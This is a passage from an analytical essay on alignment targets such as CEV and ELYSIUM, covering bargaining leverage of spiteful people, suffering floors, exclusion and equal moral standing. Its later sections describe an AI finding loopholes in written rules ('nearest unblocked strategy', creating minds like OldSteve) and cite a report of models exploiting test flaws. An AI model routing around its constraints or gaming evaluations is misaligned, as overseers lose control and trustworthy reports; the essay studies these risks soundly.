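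The problem arises even without a superintelligence that can build hell. A later review of Cederborg's post suggested an example with five people, one of them a sadist, and two goods, cake and spanking. Here *p* is one fifth. The sadist could demand all the cake if the spanking he would choose was at least four times as bad for the others as having the cake was good.

The formula also limits how bad the lesser punishment can be. If it is worth −*c* to the heretics, they will accept a certainty of it only if *c* is no more than *p*(1 + *h*) − 1, which is always less than *p* × *h*. When 1 percent of people are fanatics, the lesser punishment must therefore be less than a hundredth as bad as the maximum.

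This helps with a reader's objection to Cederborg's story. There may be a limit to how bad any outcome can be for a person. Near that limit, the two punishments would be almost equally bad, and nobody would accept one for certain to escape a small chance of the other. The objection works against the example of the million billion tortured minds if they already take a heretic close to the limit. Cederborg doubted that they would, because the maximum punishment could include horrors that no heretic can comprehend. But even if the reader is right about that example, fanatics who make up 1 percent of the value base can still demand the whole future unless the limit on *h* is below 99.

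### What exclusion and floors do to leverage

Exclusion lowers *p*, and a floor lowers *h*. The table applies each to Yudkowsky's figures.

| Remedy | Spoilers' share (*p*) | Worst future for the others (−*h*) | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | −100 | 1.01 |
| Excluding 90% of the spoilers | About 0.1% | −100 | About 0.10 |
| A floor at −1 | 1% | −1 | 0.02 |
| Both | About 0.1% | −1 | About 0.002 |

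Exclusion greatly reduces what spoilers can demand, but the ones it misses, about one person in a thousand, could still demand a tenth of the future. To match the floor's result, the designers would have to remove about 98 percent of spoilers. The imaginary screening test described earlier caught only 90 percent of malevolent people.

A higher floor leaves the spoilers with less leverage. A floor at −50 would leave them with a leverage of 0.51. A floor at 0, which forbids anything worse for people than an empty future, would reduce it to 0.01, the same as their share of the population. They would then have no more leverage than an equally large group of people who wanted all the resources for themselves but didn't want to hurt anyone.

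Suppose the designers exclude every spoiler but one. With a value base of eight billion people and *h* at 100, that person could demand only about one part in 80 million of the future. He could take everything only if *h* reached about eight billion. If 8,000 spoilers remained, they could take everything only if *h* reached about a million.

Whether *h* can get that high depends on how people value suffering. If someone minded the torment of each created mind separately, and about as much as their own, a million billion such minds would push *h* far above eight billion. *h* might not get that high for someone whose horror levelled off after the first few thousand. The designers can't settle this by improving their test for malevolence. If *h* has no limit, exclusion is sure to work only when it catches every spoiler. With a floor at −1, spoilers would have to make up half the value base before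 they could demand everything, and the designers wouldn't need to know who they were.

These results assume that the floor also applies to the negotiating baseline. Suppose the AI never lets anyone fall below −1, but the delegates' baseline is still a lottery that could end at −100. The spoilers' leverage stays at 1.01. The others hand over the future and end up at −0.01, which is above the floor, so the floor doesn't help them. If *h* were 1,000, they would be willing to go down to −9.01. The floor would protect them somewhat by stopping them at −1, but they would still lose the future and be as badly off as the floor allows.

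Exclusion must also apply to the baseline. If the delegates thought an excluded person might still win the lottery, they would keep making concessions to avoid that outcome.

### What the spoilers would actually get

Leverage is the most that others would give up, and the spoilers may get much less. Bostrom gave no rule for choosing among deals that are better for everyone than the lottery. When Yudkowsky concluded that the spoilers can take everything, he was describing what they could demand, and the others might hold out for better terms.

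To see how much the rule matters, suppose the spoilers value having all the world's resources for harmless purposes at 1, having none at 0, and creating hell for everyone else at 2. They are 1 percent of people, so the lottery is worth 0.02 to them. It is worth −0.01 to the others. Both sides would therefore prefer the lottery to be replaced by any deal that gives the spoilers between 2 and 100 percent of the resources. The next table shows which deal they would reach under different rules. The numbers are invented, and the baselines again follow suggestions by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt.

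| What happens without a deal | How the delegates choose a deal | Spoilers' share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| An empty future | Nash rule, with every person counting equally | 1% |
| Lottery | The others make a final offer | 2% |
| Lottery | Nash rule, with every person counting equally | About 3% |
| Lottery | Nash rule, with spoilers and others as two equal parties | About 52% |
| Lottery | The spoilers make a final offer | 100% |
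| Each side's own worst case | Nash rule, with every person counting equally | 100% |

The jump from 3 to 52 percent comes from ignoring how many people are on each side. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this by weighting each moral theory by its probability, so splitting a theory into identical copies doesn't change the deal. Weighting groups by their size would likewise keep the spoilers from gaining anything by bargaining as a bloc.

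Under the weighted rule with a lottery, Yudkowsky's spoilers get about 3 percent of the resources, which is three times their share of the population but far less than the entire future. This makes his example less alarming but doesn't remove the problem. The spoilers get the 2 percent they would insist on anyway, plus 1 percent of the gap between that and their leverage. Their share would grow if the others feared hell more, and they would take everything once *h* reached about 9,800. That figure may not be extreme for a superintelligence that can create minds in order to torture them.

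Changing the baseline can make the result much worse. If each side's baseline is its own worst case, the Nash rule gives the spoilers a share equal to their full leverage, up to 100 percent. They would then receive the shares listed in the leverage table, which are about 10 percent after exclusion, 2 percent with the floor and 0.2 percent with both.

When the baseline is a lottery, exclusion and floors lower the spoilers' leverage however the delegates choose a deal. If the baseline is instead an empty future, nobody has a hell to fear, so *h* makes no difference and a floor against terrible harm doesn't affect the bargaining. A spiteful person may still have another source of power.

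### Twenty cakes

That other source is the right to refuse. In the earlier example, a machine can make twenty cakes for one fanatic and nine heretics. Suppose the fanatic resents each cake a heretic gets exactly as much as he enjoys one of his own, and would also enjoy seeing the heretics tortured. Under the right to refuse, no deal may leave anyone worse off, by their own standards, than if the machine stayed off.

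Sharing the cakes equally would give everyone two. The fanatic would enjoy his two cakes and resent the other eighteen, so he would be worse off than with no new cakes, and the rule would forbid the equal split. He breaks even if he gets as many cakes as all the heretics together and gains only if he gets more, so if the machine makes all twenty, he can insist on at least ten.

He may get more than that, since the heretics are no worse off even if he takes all twenty. If the baseline is no new cakes, the Nash rule gives him eleven and each heretic one. The commenter who proposed this split admitted it wasn't especially fair.

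A ban on torture wouldn't change this outcome. The heretics never agreed to any torture, and the fanatic got his eleven cakes because the rule lets him block any deal that makes the heretics too happy, not because he threatened torture. The designers could add a floor that guarantees everyone two new cakes, but it would conflict with the rule that nobody may end up worse off by their own standards, so they would have to decide which takes priority.

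| Rule | Fanatic's new cakes | Each heretic's new cakes |
|---|---|---|
| All his wishes count | 11 | 1 |
| All his wishes count, and torture is banned | 11 | 1 |
| He is excluded | 0 | About 2.2 |
| Only his wish for his own cake counts | 2 | 2 |

Excluding the resentful man gives the heretics the most cake, but he goes from eleven cakes to none unless they choose to give him some. If the AI ignores his resentment but still counts his wish for cake, he gets two cakes like everyone else, and each heretic gives up less than a quarter of a cake compared with excluding him.

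The example also rewards people for being more spiteful. The earlier formula for spite, *a* − *s* × *b*, describes the fanatic if *a* is his own cake, *b* is the heretics' cake and *s* is 1. For other values of *s*, he can insist on at least 20*s*/(1 + *s*) of the twenty cakes. A mildly resentful man with an *s* of one quarter could insist on four, while a bitter one with an *s* of 4 could insist on sixteen. Cederborg objected to the same feature in the version of CEV with a lottery, where a hateful person can get a bigger bonus for agreeing not to punish others.

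More fanatics make the problem worse. If two of the ten each resent everyone else's cake, each would insist on at least half, leaving nothing for the other eight. With three, no division satisfies them all, and the machine has to stay off.

### Ignoring a wish but keeping the person

The last row of the cake table resembles a rule that Cederborg proposed for CEV. Under this rule, the AI would take somebody's preference about another person, say Steve, into account only if the preference counts as concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account. The rule would protect every person in the value base, so nobody would need special treatment.

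In the story of the fanatics, this removes the heretics' fear of the maximum punishment. A fanatic's delegate could no longer vote to torture them, because the wish to do so wouldn't count. At worst, he could take all the resources and leave the others with nothing. His leverage would then fall to *p*, as it does with a floor at 0, and he would keep his say about everything else. Cederborg considered this kind of influence over wishes about oneself necessary for a safe design, but far from sufficient.

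The rule needs a reliable way to recognise concern for somebody's well-being. A zealot might sincerely believe that pain on Earth will save Steve from hell. Extrapolation could remove that belief if it is false, but the designers would still need a definition of well-being for people who kept it. The zealots in Cederborg's objection to davidad raise another difficulty. They want an AI that fulfils its duty to punish heretics, and they could present this as a wish about the AI's character rather than about Steve.

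The rule might also ignore wishes that Ben needs it to count. His wish that the AI keep Ann away from him is partly about Ann, but it isn't concern for her well-being, and she wouldn't approve of it. The designers would presumably want to treat it as a wish about Ben's own safety, but then Ann might describe her wishes about him as wishes about her own peace of mind. The designers would need a way to decide whom a preference is about, perhaps based on whose body or home it would affect.

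### A majority that mildly wants the rest hurt

Without the lottery, a majority could hurt the rest even if it hardly cared about doing so. For example, 51 percent of eight billion people might mildly enjoy seeing the other 49 percent hurt. On a scale where a good life is worth 1, each member of the majority would gain 0.01, and each victim would fall from 1 to −1.

In an ordinary vote, the majority wins and has no reason to offer the others anything. Its 4.08 billion members gain about 41 million units in total, while the 3.92 billion victims lose 7.84 billion, nearly 200 times as much. The majority's wish is mild, but this doesn't help the victims because each vote counts the same regardless of how much the voter cares.

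With a lottery, the victims could at least bargain. Each member of the mild majority would expect to gain only 0.0051 from it, about half a percent of a good life, and would accept any favour worth more than that. The victims might therefore escape by giving up little. But they would be willing to give up a great deal, because the majority's leverage is 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. If the majority could make a final offer, it could demand everything they had.

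Screening for malevolence may miss this majority altogether. Its members might be kind to their families, honest at work and horrified by torture, yet still slightly pleased when a group they dislike suffers. That alone doesn't make them malevolent. If a test couldn't distinguish the majority from everyone else, it would exclude about the same fraction of both, and the majority would still have 51 percent of the votes.

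A test sensitive enough to find every member of the majority would exclude more than half of humanity. The designers could change the result by removing only a little over 160 million of them. But someone who controlled the test could just as easily remove people from a decent majority and give a cruel minority the winning vote.

A floor at 0 would protect the 49 percent without anyone having to find the people who want to hurt them, if its wording covered that harm. It wouldn't give them a fair share, because in an ordinary vote the majority could still take all the resources and leave them with lives no better than an empty future. To prevent that, the designers would need a higher floor or a voting rule that gives the majority a reason to share.

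## Whether a written floor holds when the AI has adopted a wish to harm

Careless wording can leave gaps in a floor, but Cederborg thinks even careful wording fails if the AI itself wants to hurt someone. The designers would have to outwit an AI far cleverer than they are, using only rules they wrote before it began looking for ways around them.

### Cederborg's argument

Cederborg has in mind a powerful AI that acts on its own, takes its goals from billions of people by the same rules for each, and gives nobody special protection. His argument has four premises:

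1. Some people want others to be hurt. If everyone's wishes count, the AI will adopt some of these wishes as its own.
2. People write the floor, so it covers only harms that people can foresee.
3. An AI much cleverer than people can think of harms that they can't foresee.
4. An AI that wants to hurt Ben will look for such a harm and use it.

If all four are true, Ben gets hurt even though the AI obeys every word of the floor.

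Cederborg compares relying on a written floor to locking an AI in a box. Engineers might seal every hole they can find, but a cleverer AI might find one they can't. If it matters that the AI stays in the box, they should avoid building one that wants to leave. Likewise, he thinks Ben's safety depends much more on what the AI wants to do to him than on the rules that restrain it.

His argument is about harms that no human can think of, so he can't describe the one that would defeat a floor. He accepts that designers could write a rule against each of the two harms he does describe. A floor that rules out both wouldn't refute him, but it would make his second premise less obvious.

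### Two harms that break no rule

The first example concerns a "membrane", a boundary around a person that an AI must not cross. Cederborg imagined a very strict one around a man called Steve. The AI may do nothing that changes what Steve does or experiences, and it can't get any information from inside the boundary. But it has adopted Bob's wish to hurt Steve, and Bob knew Steve before anyone built the AI. It creates minds that Steve would care about, hurts them, and makes sure he never finds out. Bob already knows what sort of minds to create, so the AI doesn't need to look inside the membrane.

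This arguably harms Steve even though he notices nothing, since few parents would agree that secretly torturing their child does the parents no harm. The created minds suffer whether or not Steve is harmed.

The second example is a reply to *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024), which suggested giving every person a separate utopia. An AI "advocate" would build each one according to its owner's extrapolated volition. A few baseline rules would apply everywhere, including "no unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it" and a ban on using a utopia as a weapon. An advocate could create new minds only if those minds enthusiastically consented to being created.

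In this example, Bob doesn't want to hurt anyone and would prefer a world with no heretics and no suffering. But it matters to him that an ethical AI built his utopia, and he believes that an ethical AI must punish any heretics who exist. Steve is a heretic, so Bob's advocate sets out to punish him.

The rules forbid torture, so the advocate designs a mind that Cederborg calls OldSteve. Steve would turn into OldSteve under certain circumstances, and regards him as a version of himself. OldSteve believes he has a moral duty to exist, so he enthusiastically consents to being created. Nobody tortures him, and he suffers horribly only because of how his own mind works. The advocate can make many slightly different copies of him and keep them alive for a long time.

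### Roko's replies

Roko first answered that this would be a problem only if the advocates were much more powerful than the AIs that check for aggression. Cederborg replied that his example already assumed perfect enforcement. Even flawless police can't help Steve if nobody has broken a law. An AI that tried to prevent all bad things, even those that broke no rule, might help him, but the proposal didn't include such an AI or explain how to define "bad".

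Roko then suggested that the rules could come from AI-assisted negotiations rather than from humans alone. But negotiations need a baseline, and Cederborg pointed to the imagined lottery as one that sounds reasonable yet favours people who want to hurt others.

Distance is another possible safeguard, but it may not protect people from Bob's advocate. Roko observed that most human conflicts are between people near each other, and that people rarely start a vendetta against someone on another continent. People have limited time and soon lose interest, whereas Bob's advocate has neither limitation and believes it has a duty to find heretics.

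Roko also proposed letting anyone block a computation in Bob's utopia by giving up as many resources as it used. The system would then destroy both sets of resources. Cederborg objected that ten people who only wanted long lives, and had little use for most of their resources, could shut down nine people they disliked while losing little they valued. Steve also couldn't use this rule to stop OldSteve's suffering, because he would never learn about it.

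Another suggestion was to hide people from those who would harm them. Under a "cosmic block", Steve could stop other utopias from learning anything about him except the results of a few fixed tests, such as whether torture was happening in his utopia. Roko later described a stronger version in which Bob's advocate couldn't know that Steve existed, which would mean deleting Steve from Bob's memory.

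Cederborg answered that the advocate would still want to punish any heretic it could find. It might learn about Steve while negotiating with other advocates over who should share a utopia, or from his effects on his family and colleagues. Removing all those traces would damage everyone's memories. Two friends might no longer know why they almost stopped speaking years ago, and the designers would have to extrapolate what people want from minds with missing memories. A commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* had also proposed deleting people from others' memories. Cederborg replied that the fanatics want heretics punished whoever they are.

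Roko found another weakness in the idea. Even if Bob had forgotten Steve, his advocate could create "OldEve", modelled on someone with a similar personality.

To protect OldSteve himself, Roko proposed informed consent and a right to exit. The idea came from Scott Alexander's essay about an archipelago of self-governing communities, where every child learns about the other communities and how to leave. OldSteve would likewise get an honest education and the choice to opt out. Cederborg replied that OldSteve never lacked information. His suffering comes from within, so moving to another utopia probably wouldn't end it, and he would be unlikely to choose death because he believes he has a duty to exist.

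Roko accepted that there is no sharp line between willing submissives and people who unwisely consent to torture. He thought informed consent was the neatest boundary, perhaps with a further test of how much of a being's existence is actually miserable. That test comes close to a floor on suffering.

### A floor on what people feel

ELYSIUM's rule forbids the act of torture. A floor on extreme suffering would depend on what a being feels, regardless of the cause. It would forbid creating OldSteve because he would suffer horribly, whether or not he consented to exist. It would also protect the minds hidden from Steve if it covered everyone who would exist under a given option.

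But one exception could still allow OldSteve. On the definition suggested earlier, a person is below the floor only if they would take a way out at that moment, so a climber may push on with frozen fingers. OldSteve might refuse every way out because he thinks he has a duty to endure. He would then count as willing, like the climber, even though the advocate designed him to be willing. The designers could deny this exception to minds that an AI has created and judge those minds only by how much they suffer.

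The table adds a third case, in which the AI creates a contented double of Steve who spends his life destroying everything Steve worked for.

| What the AI does | Strict membrane around Steve | ELYSIUM's ban on torture | Floor on extreme suffering, with no exception for created minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly tortures minds Steve cares about | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Secretly creates OldSteve | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
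| Secretly creates the contented double | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The floor therefore rules out both of Cederborg's examples but not every way of wronging Steve. Ann's delegate could also ask for Ben to live just above the floor for the rest of his life. And if the floor allows a small risk of torture, an AI that counts Ben's pain as a gain would have a reason to expose him to as much risk as the floor permits, while an AI with no wish to harm him would put him at risk only for some other benefit.

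Even so, a floor on felt suffering is a serious answer to the second premise. The people who write it don't have to foresee every method of causing agony, because an unfamiliar method still breaches the floor if someone ends up in agony.

The floor works only if the AI recognises the suffering. If the designers gave it a fixed checklist, an AI that wanted Steve punished could search trillions of possible minds for one that suffered terribly but passed every item. It would be safer to base the floor on the AI's own best estimate of what each mind feels. Bob's advocate chooses OldSteve because it expects him to suffer, so the floor would forbid creating him. But the designers would have to make sure the AI's concept of suffering matched theirs, and that the AI used the same estimates when applying the floor as when making its plans.

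### Whether the AI would look for gaps

An AI can find a way around a floor without resenting it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes how an AI may respond when designers forbid its highest-rated plan. The AI moves to its next choice, which may be almost the same plan, changed just enough to escape the ban.

In the article's example, programmers build an AI to make people happy, and it plans to give them heroin. They add a penalty for that, so it considers cocaine. After they penalise every prohibited drug, it considers inventing a new one. They stop it from forcing drugs on people, so it plans to pay humans to do it. Eventually it becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

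An AI with a floor picks the highest-scoring option that the floor permits. If the floor forbids its top choice, what it picks instead depends on why that choice scored well. Suppose the floor forbids a plan for a factory that would make cheap medicine but whose fumes would put Ben in agony. If the plan scored well because of the medicine, the best permitted alternative probably makes medicine without the fumes. If it scored well because of Ben's agony, the best permitted alternative probably hurts him as much as the floor allows. A floor therefore works better against selfishness and indifference than against spite.

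According to Arbital, the problem is likely when three conditions hold:

- The AI searches for whatever best achieves its goal.
- It has too many options for people to check them all. In noughts and crosses, a designer could ban the centre square and be sure that no other square did the same job, because there are only nine.
- It doesn't fully grasp what people value. If it did, a single instruction to avoid anything bad would be enough.

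All three could be true of an AI that had adopted Ann's wish. How the AI interprets the floor matters more than whether it sincerely holds the floor as its own goal. An AI that cared only about the wording would never cheat, but it would still create Steve's contented double. It would reject the double as well if it cared about the floor's purpose, which is to stop anyone from making other people's lives miserable. But designers who knew how to give an AI that purpose would have little reason to give it Ann's wish too.

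METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that current models exploit flaws in their tests or use methods that the rules forbid. When it counted cheating as failure, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of the software tasks that take people about 11 hours. The figure rose to over 270 hours when cheating counted as success, but METR considered neither estimate robust. This suggests that stating a rule may not be enough to make an AI follow the rule's purpose, though it does not show that the models wish to harm anyone.

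Arbital recommends letting an AI choose only from kinds of plan that people have approved, instead of allowing everything they haven't banned. Bob's advocate could then create only kinds of minds that people had already examined, which would rule out OldSteve. This restriction would also rule out good things that nobody had yet imagined, which are much of the reason for building a superintelligence. A commenter on the article doubted that anyone sensible would build an AI to maximise something and then add penalties for bad ways of doing it, because the design looks doomed. Adding a floor to everyone's unfiltered wishes is uncomfortably similar to that design.

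*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* considers whether an AI given sample restrictions could infer very different ones, such as a rule against imprisoning small children. If it could, a floor might cover harms that the people who wrote it hadn't foreseen. The post leaves the question open and warns that the AI might learn to manipulate people instead. A commenter mentioned Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Several times, when the rules of a naval wargame changed, Eurisko found a similar strategy that the new rules still allowed. But it was trying to win, not to understand why the rules had changed.

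Alternatively, the designers could ask an AI that hadn't adopted any of Ann's wishes to write the floor. In comments on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg argued that people can define a goal indirectly and leave the details to an AI, but they can't delegate the choice of the goal itself, however clever the AI is. An AI without the right standard can't notice that it is heading for disaster, just as a paperclip-making AI has no reason to conclude that it should want something else. It might even persuade its users to accept a terrible proposal without realising that anything was wrong.

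This is a good objection to letting an AI decide what the floor is for, but it is weaker if people have already settled the purpose and only want help with the wording. They could ask the AI to find plans that satisfy the floor but would horrify people, then judge the results themselves. That might have uncovered OldSteve. But people can judge only the harms they are able to understand, and Cederborg is also worried about harms beyond their understanding.

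### Whether the AI would want to hurt anyone

Cederborg's first premise is more plausible for some designs than for others. In ELYSIUM, each advocate serves one person, so Bob's advocate need not have any goal that weighs against its duty to punish Steve. CEV has one AI for everyone, and it counts Ben's objection as well as Ann's wish to hurt him. If Ben's objection prevails, the AI has no overall reason to hurt him and won't look for gaps in the floor.

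Ann's wish can still prevail if she has leverage, and people who don't share it may vote for it. Cederborg gave an example in the comments on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. Only half of the heretics are willing to convert, and the fanatics offer to spare them if they vote to punish the rest. Because the delegates act as if a lottery will decide, those speaking for the potential converts accept. The fanatics and half of the heretics then support having the AI hurt the other half, although only the fanatics wanted anyone hurt.

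The first premise therefore depends on how the designers combine people's wishes, and this is what Cederborg wants to change.

### Filtering the AI's wishes about other people

Cederborg's rule in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* counts a wish about Steve only if it is concern for his well-being or he would approve of it. This would stop the AI from adopting the wish to hurt him, so the floor would not be needed to block it.

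He later put the idea in terms of the AI's preferences instead of the person's wishes, saying that each person should have a meaningful influence over which preferences any powerful AI adopts about them. This helps with Bob, whose wish is about the character of the AI that builds his utopia. However Bob describes the wish, it would give his advocate a preference about Steve, and Steve would have a say in whether the advocate adopts it.

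Cederborg argued that this influence wouldn't create contradictions, because Steve would influence preferences about Steve and Bob would influence preferences about Bob. Contradictions arise when people get control over everything they care about, since two people may care about the same historical monument. His proposal doesn't promise that either will like what the AI does with the monument. Roko replied that influence over a single AI's preferences would cause much more conflict, and that the point of ELYSIUM was to give people control over places that don't overlap. But Bob's advocate could still want to punish Steve even if Bob and Steve controlled separate places.

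Cederborg would reject any plan that clearly lacks such influence, but a plan that has it may still be dangerous.

The wording of his rule may have gaps too, but an AI that hasn't yet adopted a wish to harm has no reason to look for them. Ann's delegate has a reason if it is already bargaining when the rule applies, because it could rephrase her wish to get it past the rule. The designers would therefore do better to filter the wishes before the delegates begin. Yudkowsky's three-stage process takes a similar precaution by deleting people's worries about the coming check.

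The rule also leaves open how to treat people who don't exist yet. Roko pointed out that Bob's advocate might decide Bob has a general preference for harming people, then create new people and hurt them, stopping just short of torture. No existing person is the target, so nobody is there to object. Roko also expected that most people, given the resources, would want a private world full of others, with themselves at the top. The other people in that world might agree to this and still be worse off than they could have been.

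If the rule depends on the approval of the created people, an advocate can design people who approve, as happened with OldSteve. If the rule counts only concern for their well-being, it might disregard harmless wishes, such as a couple's wish for a child mainly because they would enjoy being parents. Until someone settles these cases, created minds would still need a floor even if the AI filtered out every wish to harm an existing person.

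### Whether exclusion avoids the problem

Exclusion also targets the first premise, because it removes some of the people whose wishes could make the AI want to harm others. But any realistic test would miss some of them. The hypothetical screening test described earlier missed 8 million malevolent people, and under ELYSIUM each would have an advocate. Those advocates could still look for gaps in the rules, even though they would be vastly outnumbered.

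Bob would probably pass even a perfect test for malevolence. He has no wish to hurt anyone, and his advocate punishes Steve because of what Bob believes about ethical AI. Extrapolation might correct that belief, but if it doesn't, excluding malevolent people won't help Steve. The test would also pass people who feel brief spite towards a rival, or who would burn a stranger's money when nobody could tell, as long as they had no lasting disposition to want others harmed.

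In a later comment on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg argues that Steve should reject that version of CEV even if nobody in the value base is a fanatic or feels any hatred, because the AI would still form preferences about Steve that he couldn't influence. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* claims more broadly that such problems are inherent in any AI built to do what a group wants.

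This is harder to accept, because it isn't clear why the AI would want Steve hurt if nobody does. Cederborg answers that things can go wrong even when no one can describe in advance how. That is a reason for caution, but it applies to almost any untried design, including one that follows his own rule.

His argument against exclusion is more convincing if harmful wishes remain after the designers exclude malevolent people. The money-burning experiments and Bob's case both suggest that such wishes might remain. If the designers could reliably recognise wishes to harm, a rule that ignores them could apply to ordinary people as well as to Ann.

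## Whether excluding a whole person violates equal moral standing

Excluding Ann takes away her whole say in the AI's goals, including on matters that have nothing to do with Ben. Whether this wrongs her depends on whether equal moral standing entitles her to an equal say.

### Standing without a say

People often have moral standing in places where they have no say. A tourist can't vote in the country she is visiting, but its police still have to protect her. The European Court of Human Rights relied on a similar distinction in *Hirst v. the United Kingdom (No. 2)* (2005), a case about Britain's ban on voting by prisoners. The judges stressed that prisoners lose their liberty but keep almost all their other rights, including the rights to marry, practise a religion, go to court and be free from ill-treatment.

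Ann could be in the same position after exclusion. If the designers removed her from the value base but kept her under the floor's protection, the AI would give her wishes no weight but could never let anyone torture her. Without a floor, she would have to rely on the goodwill of the other nine.

Arbital points out that builders who don't extrapolate other people's volitions may still care about those people. But the article recognises that this reasoning proves too much. The builders could use it to leave out everyone except themselves, since they might be kind people with good reason to fear what strangers want.

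Other people's goodwill may also protect an excluded person less well than a say of her own. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill warned that rulers tend to overlook the interests of people who have no vote, and that even when rulers consider those interests, they see them differently from the people concerned. The other nine might sincerely decide that Ann's children would be better off with another family. A floor against torture would not prevent that, and Ann's objection would count only if someone in the value base took it up.

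### A five-step argument against exclusion

An opponent of exclusion could argue as follows:

1. All persons have equal moral standing.
2. Equal standing gives each person an equal claim to a say in the AI's goals.
3. Others may withdraw someone's say only as far as preventing harm requires.
4. Most of a malevolent person's preferences are harmless.
5. So excluding the whole person takes away too much.

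Excluding a person removes all of their influence, but preventing harm requires removing only the share that would go towards hurting others. If that share is *k*, the excess is 1 − *k*. For example, if Ann would use 5 percent of her influence to hurt Ben, excluding her removes 20 times as much as necessary.

Mistaken exclusions make the excess larger. The imaginary screening test described earlier excluded 468 million people, of whom 72 million were malevolent. If each of those 72 million would spend a tenth of their influence on harm, only about 1.5 percent of the influence the designers took away would have gone toward harm.

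Few people would now reject the first premise, but John Locke came close. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he wrote that a murderer has declared war on all mankind, and that people may destroy him like a lion or a tiger. If this meant that a murderer had no moral standing, torturing him for fun wouldn't wrong him, which is hard to believe. In any case, Ann hasn't murdered anyone. Tying standing to the capacity for moral reasoning might exclude some malevolent people, but it would also exclude babies. A defender of exclusion would do better to accept that Ann is an equal and deny that equals must have an equal say.

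### Whether equals are owed an equal say

The philosopher Richard Arneson denies that excluding a person violates equal moral standing. In *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), he argues that people should judge a political system as a tool, by its results. A vote is a small amount of power over other people, and Arneson thinks nobody has a basic right to such power. People should have it only if this leads to better outcomes. On this view, refusing Ann a say is like refusing a pilot's licence to someone who can't fly but whose welfare still counts as much as the passengers'.

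Arneson's view supports whatever works best, which may not be exclusion. The results of exclusion include wrongful exclusions, abuse by the people who run the screening, and fights over the definition of malevolence. If a narrower rule protected Ben equally well, there would be little to gain from silencing Ann about her children's school.

His view could also justify removing people far less dangerous than Ann, if the future would be slightly better without their influence. Carlsmith raises a similar worry about leaving AI systems out of the value base. If we exclude them because their values differ from ours and would make the future worse by our standards, the same reason applies to many humans. Taken to its limit, it would lead the builders to include only themselves.

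Jeremy Waldron gives the opposite answer in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Sincere and thoughtful people disagree about justice, and they can't settle their disagreement by giving power to those with the right opinions, because they also disagree about who those people are. An equal vote respects each person as someone capable of judging what is right. Taking away someone's vote because she might use it badly treats her judgment as worth less than other people's. Waldron therefore calls participation "the right of rights", a phrase from the radical journalist William Cobbett.

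But Ann's wish to hurt Ben isn't a judgment about justice, because she doesn't claim that he deserves to suffer. Waldron's argument gives more protection to a zealot's sincere but terrible opinion about what heretics deserve than to Ann's spite. It does protect her opinions about schools and taxes, which excluding her would also silence.

Thomas Christiano's argument in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) depends less on people having opinions about justice. He argues that because everyone is biased towards their own interests and tends to misunderstand other people's, rulers must treat people as equals in a way that everyone can see, as an equal vote does. If Ann were excluded, she would have to take the word of the people who left her out that the AI was fair.

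Christiano thinks that, by the same principle, a majority has no authority to strip a minority of its basic liberties or let people fall below an economic minimum, because this would publicly treat them as inferiors. His argument therefore supports both Ann's claim to a say and a floor to protect Ben.

Waldron's view is harder to reconcile with protective floors. He opposes letting judges overturn laws under a bill of rights because people disagree about rights too. A permanent floor would similarly take some questions out of everyone's control, but unlike exclusion, it would do so equally for everyone.

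These arguments for an equal say are weaker when applied to CEV, because having a say in CEV doesn't involve doing anything. Voters argue, listen and make up their minds, whereas Ann could be asleep while the AI works out what she would want. This doesn't seem to be the kind of participation that Waldron values. Christiano's argument applies better to CEV, since people can see whether the rule counts everyone even if they can't follow the calculation. The second premise is therefore plausible, but less secure than the claim that citizens should have equal votes.

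### Whether people can forfeit their say

The third premise assumes that preventing harm is the only good reason to take away someone's say. Forfeiture theories offer another. In *The Rights Forfeiture Theory of Punishment* (2012), Christopher Heath Wellman argues that the state may punish a wrongdoer because he has lost his right not to be punished. If Ann had forfeited her say, removing it wouldn't wrong her, even if Ben were already safe.

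But Ann would have to do something wrong to forfeit her rights, and she has never touched Ben. If she could forfeit them just by having a wish, people would be punished for their character.

A torturer is different because he has acted, but he may not have forfeited everything. Alan Goldman argued in *The Paradox of Punishment* (1979) that wrongdoers lose only rights equivalent to those they violated. On this view, a man who rigged elections might lose his own vote. A torturer has violated much more serious rights and might forfeit his freedom for many years. It is less clear why he should also lose all say over his own medical care for as long as the AI exists.

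A defender of exclusion could appeal to self-defence instead of blame. In *Self-Defense* (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined that somebody has pushed a man off a cliff and he will crush you when he lands. He has done nothing wrong, but Thomson thought you may deflect him even if this kills him. Ann could likewise be a threat to Ben without being guilty of anything.

But people defending themselves may use only as much force as they need. If Ben can step out of the way, he may not kill the falling man. So self-defence justifies taking away Ann's influence over Ben, but justifies taking away the rest of her influence only if nothing narrower would protect him.

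Perhaps nothing narrower than excluding Ann would protect Ben. If Cederborg is right that a clever AI with a wish to harm can get around a written floor, and if the designers can't filter out the wish itself, they may have to exclude the person who has it. The moral argument then depends on whether narrower protections work, which is an engineering question, and on how much extra safety is worth. Suppose a narrow rule leaves Ben with a one in a million chance of being tortured, and excluding Ann would halve it. The third premise doesn't settle whether that small gain justifies taking away her whole say.

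### When harmless and cruel wishes are entangled

Counting wishes may be the wrong way to defend the fourth premise. A man could have a thousand mild, harmless wishes and one hatred that matters more to him than all of them together. Most of his influence would then go towards hurting someone.

A malevolent person's wish may seem harmless but depend on a wish to hurt someone. Suppose Ann wants to stay in her home town, where Ben also lives. She may want to stay because the sight of her frightens him. The AI could ask whether she would still want to stay if her staying had no effect on Ben. If she would, her wish should count. If she would want it only a third as much, the AI could give it a third of the weight.

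This test works badly for someone whose cruelty has shaped everything he cares about. A father might want his sons to be strong, respected and close to him, where all of this means joining him in beating up weaker boys. There might be no clear answer to what he would want for them without the cruelty. The AI would then have to count the wish as it is, discard it, or invent a kinder one for him.

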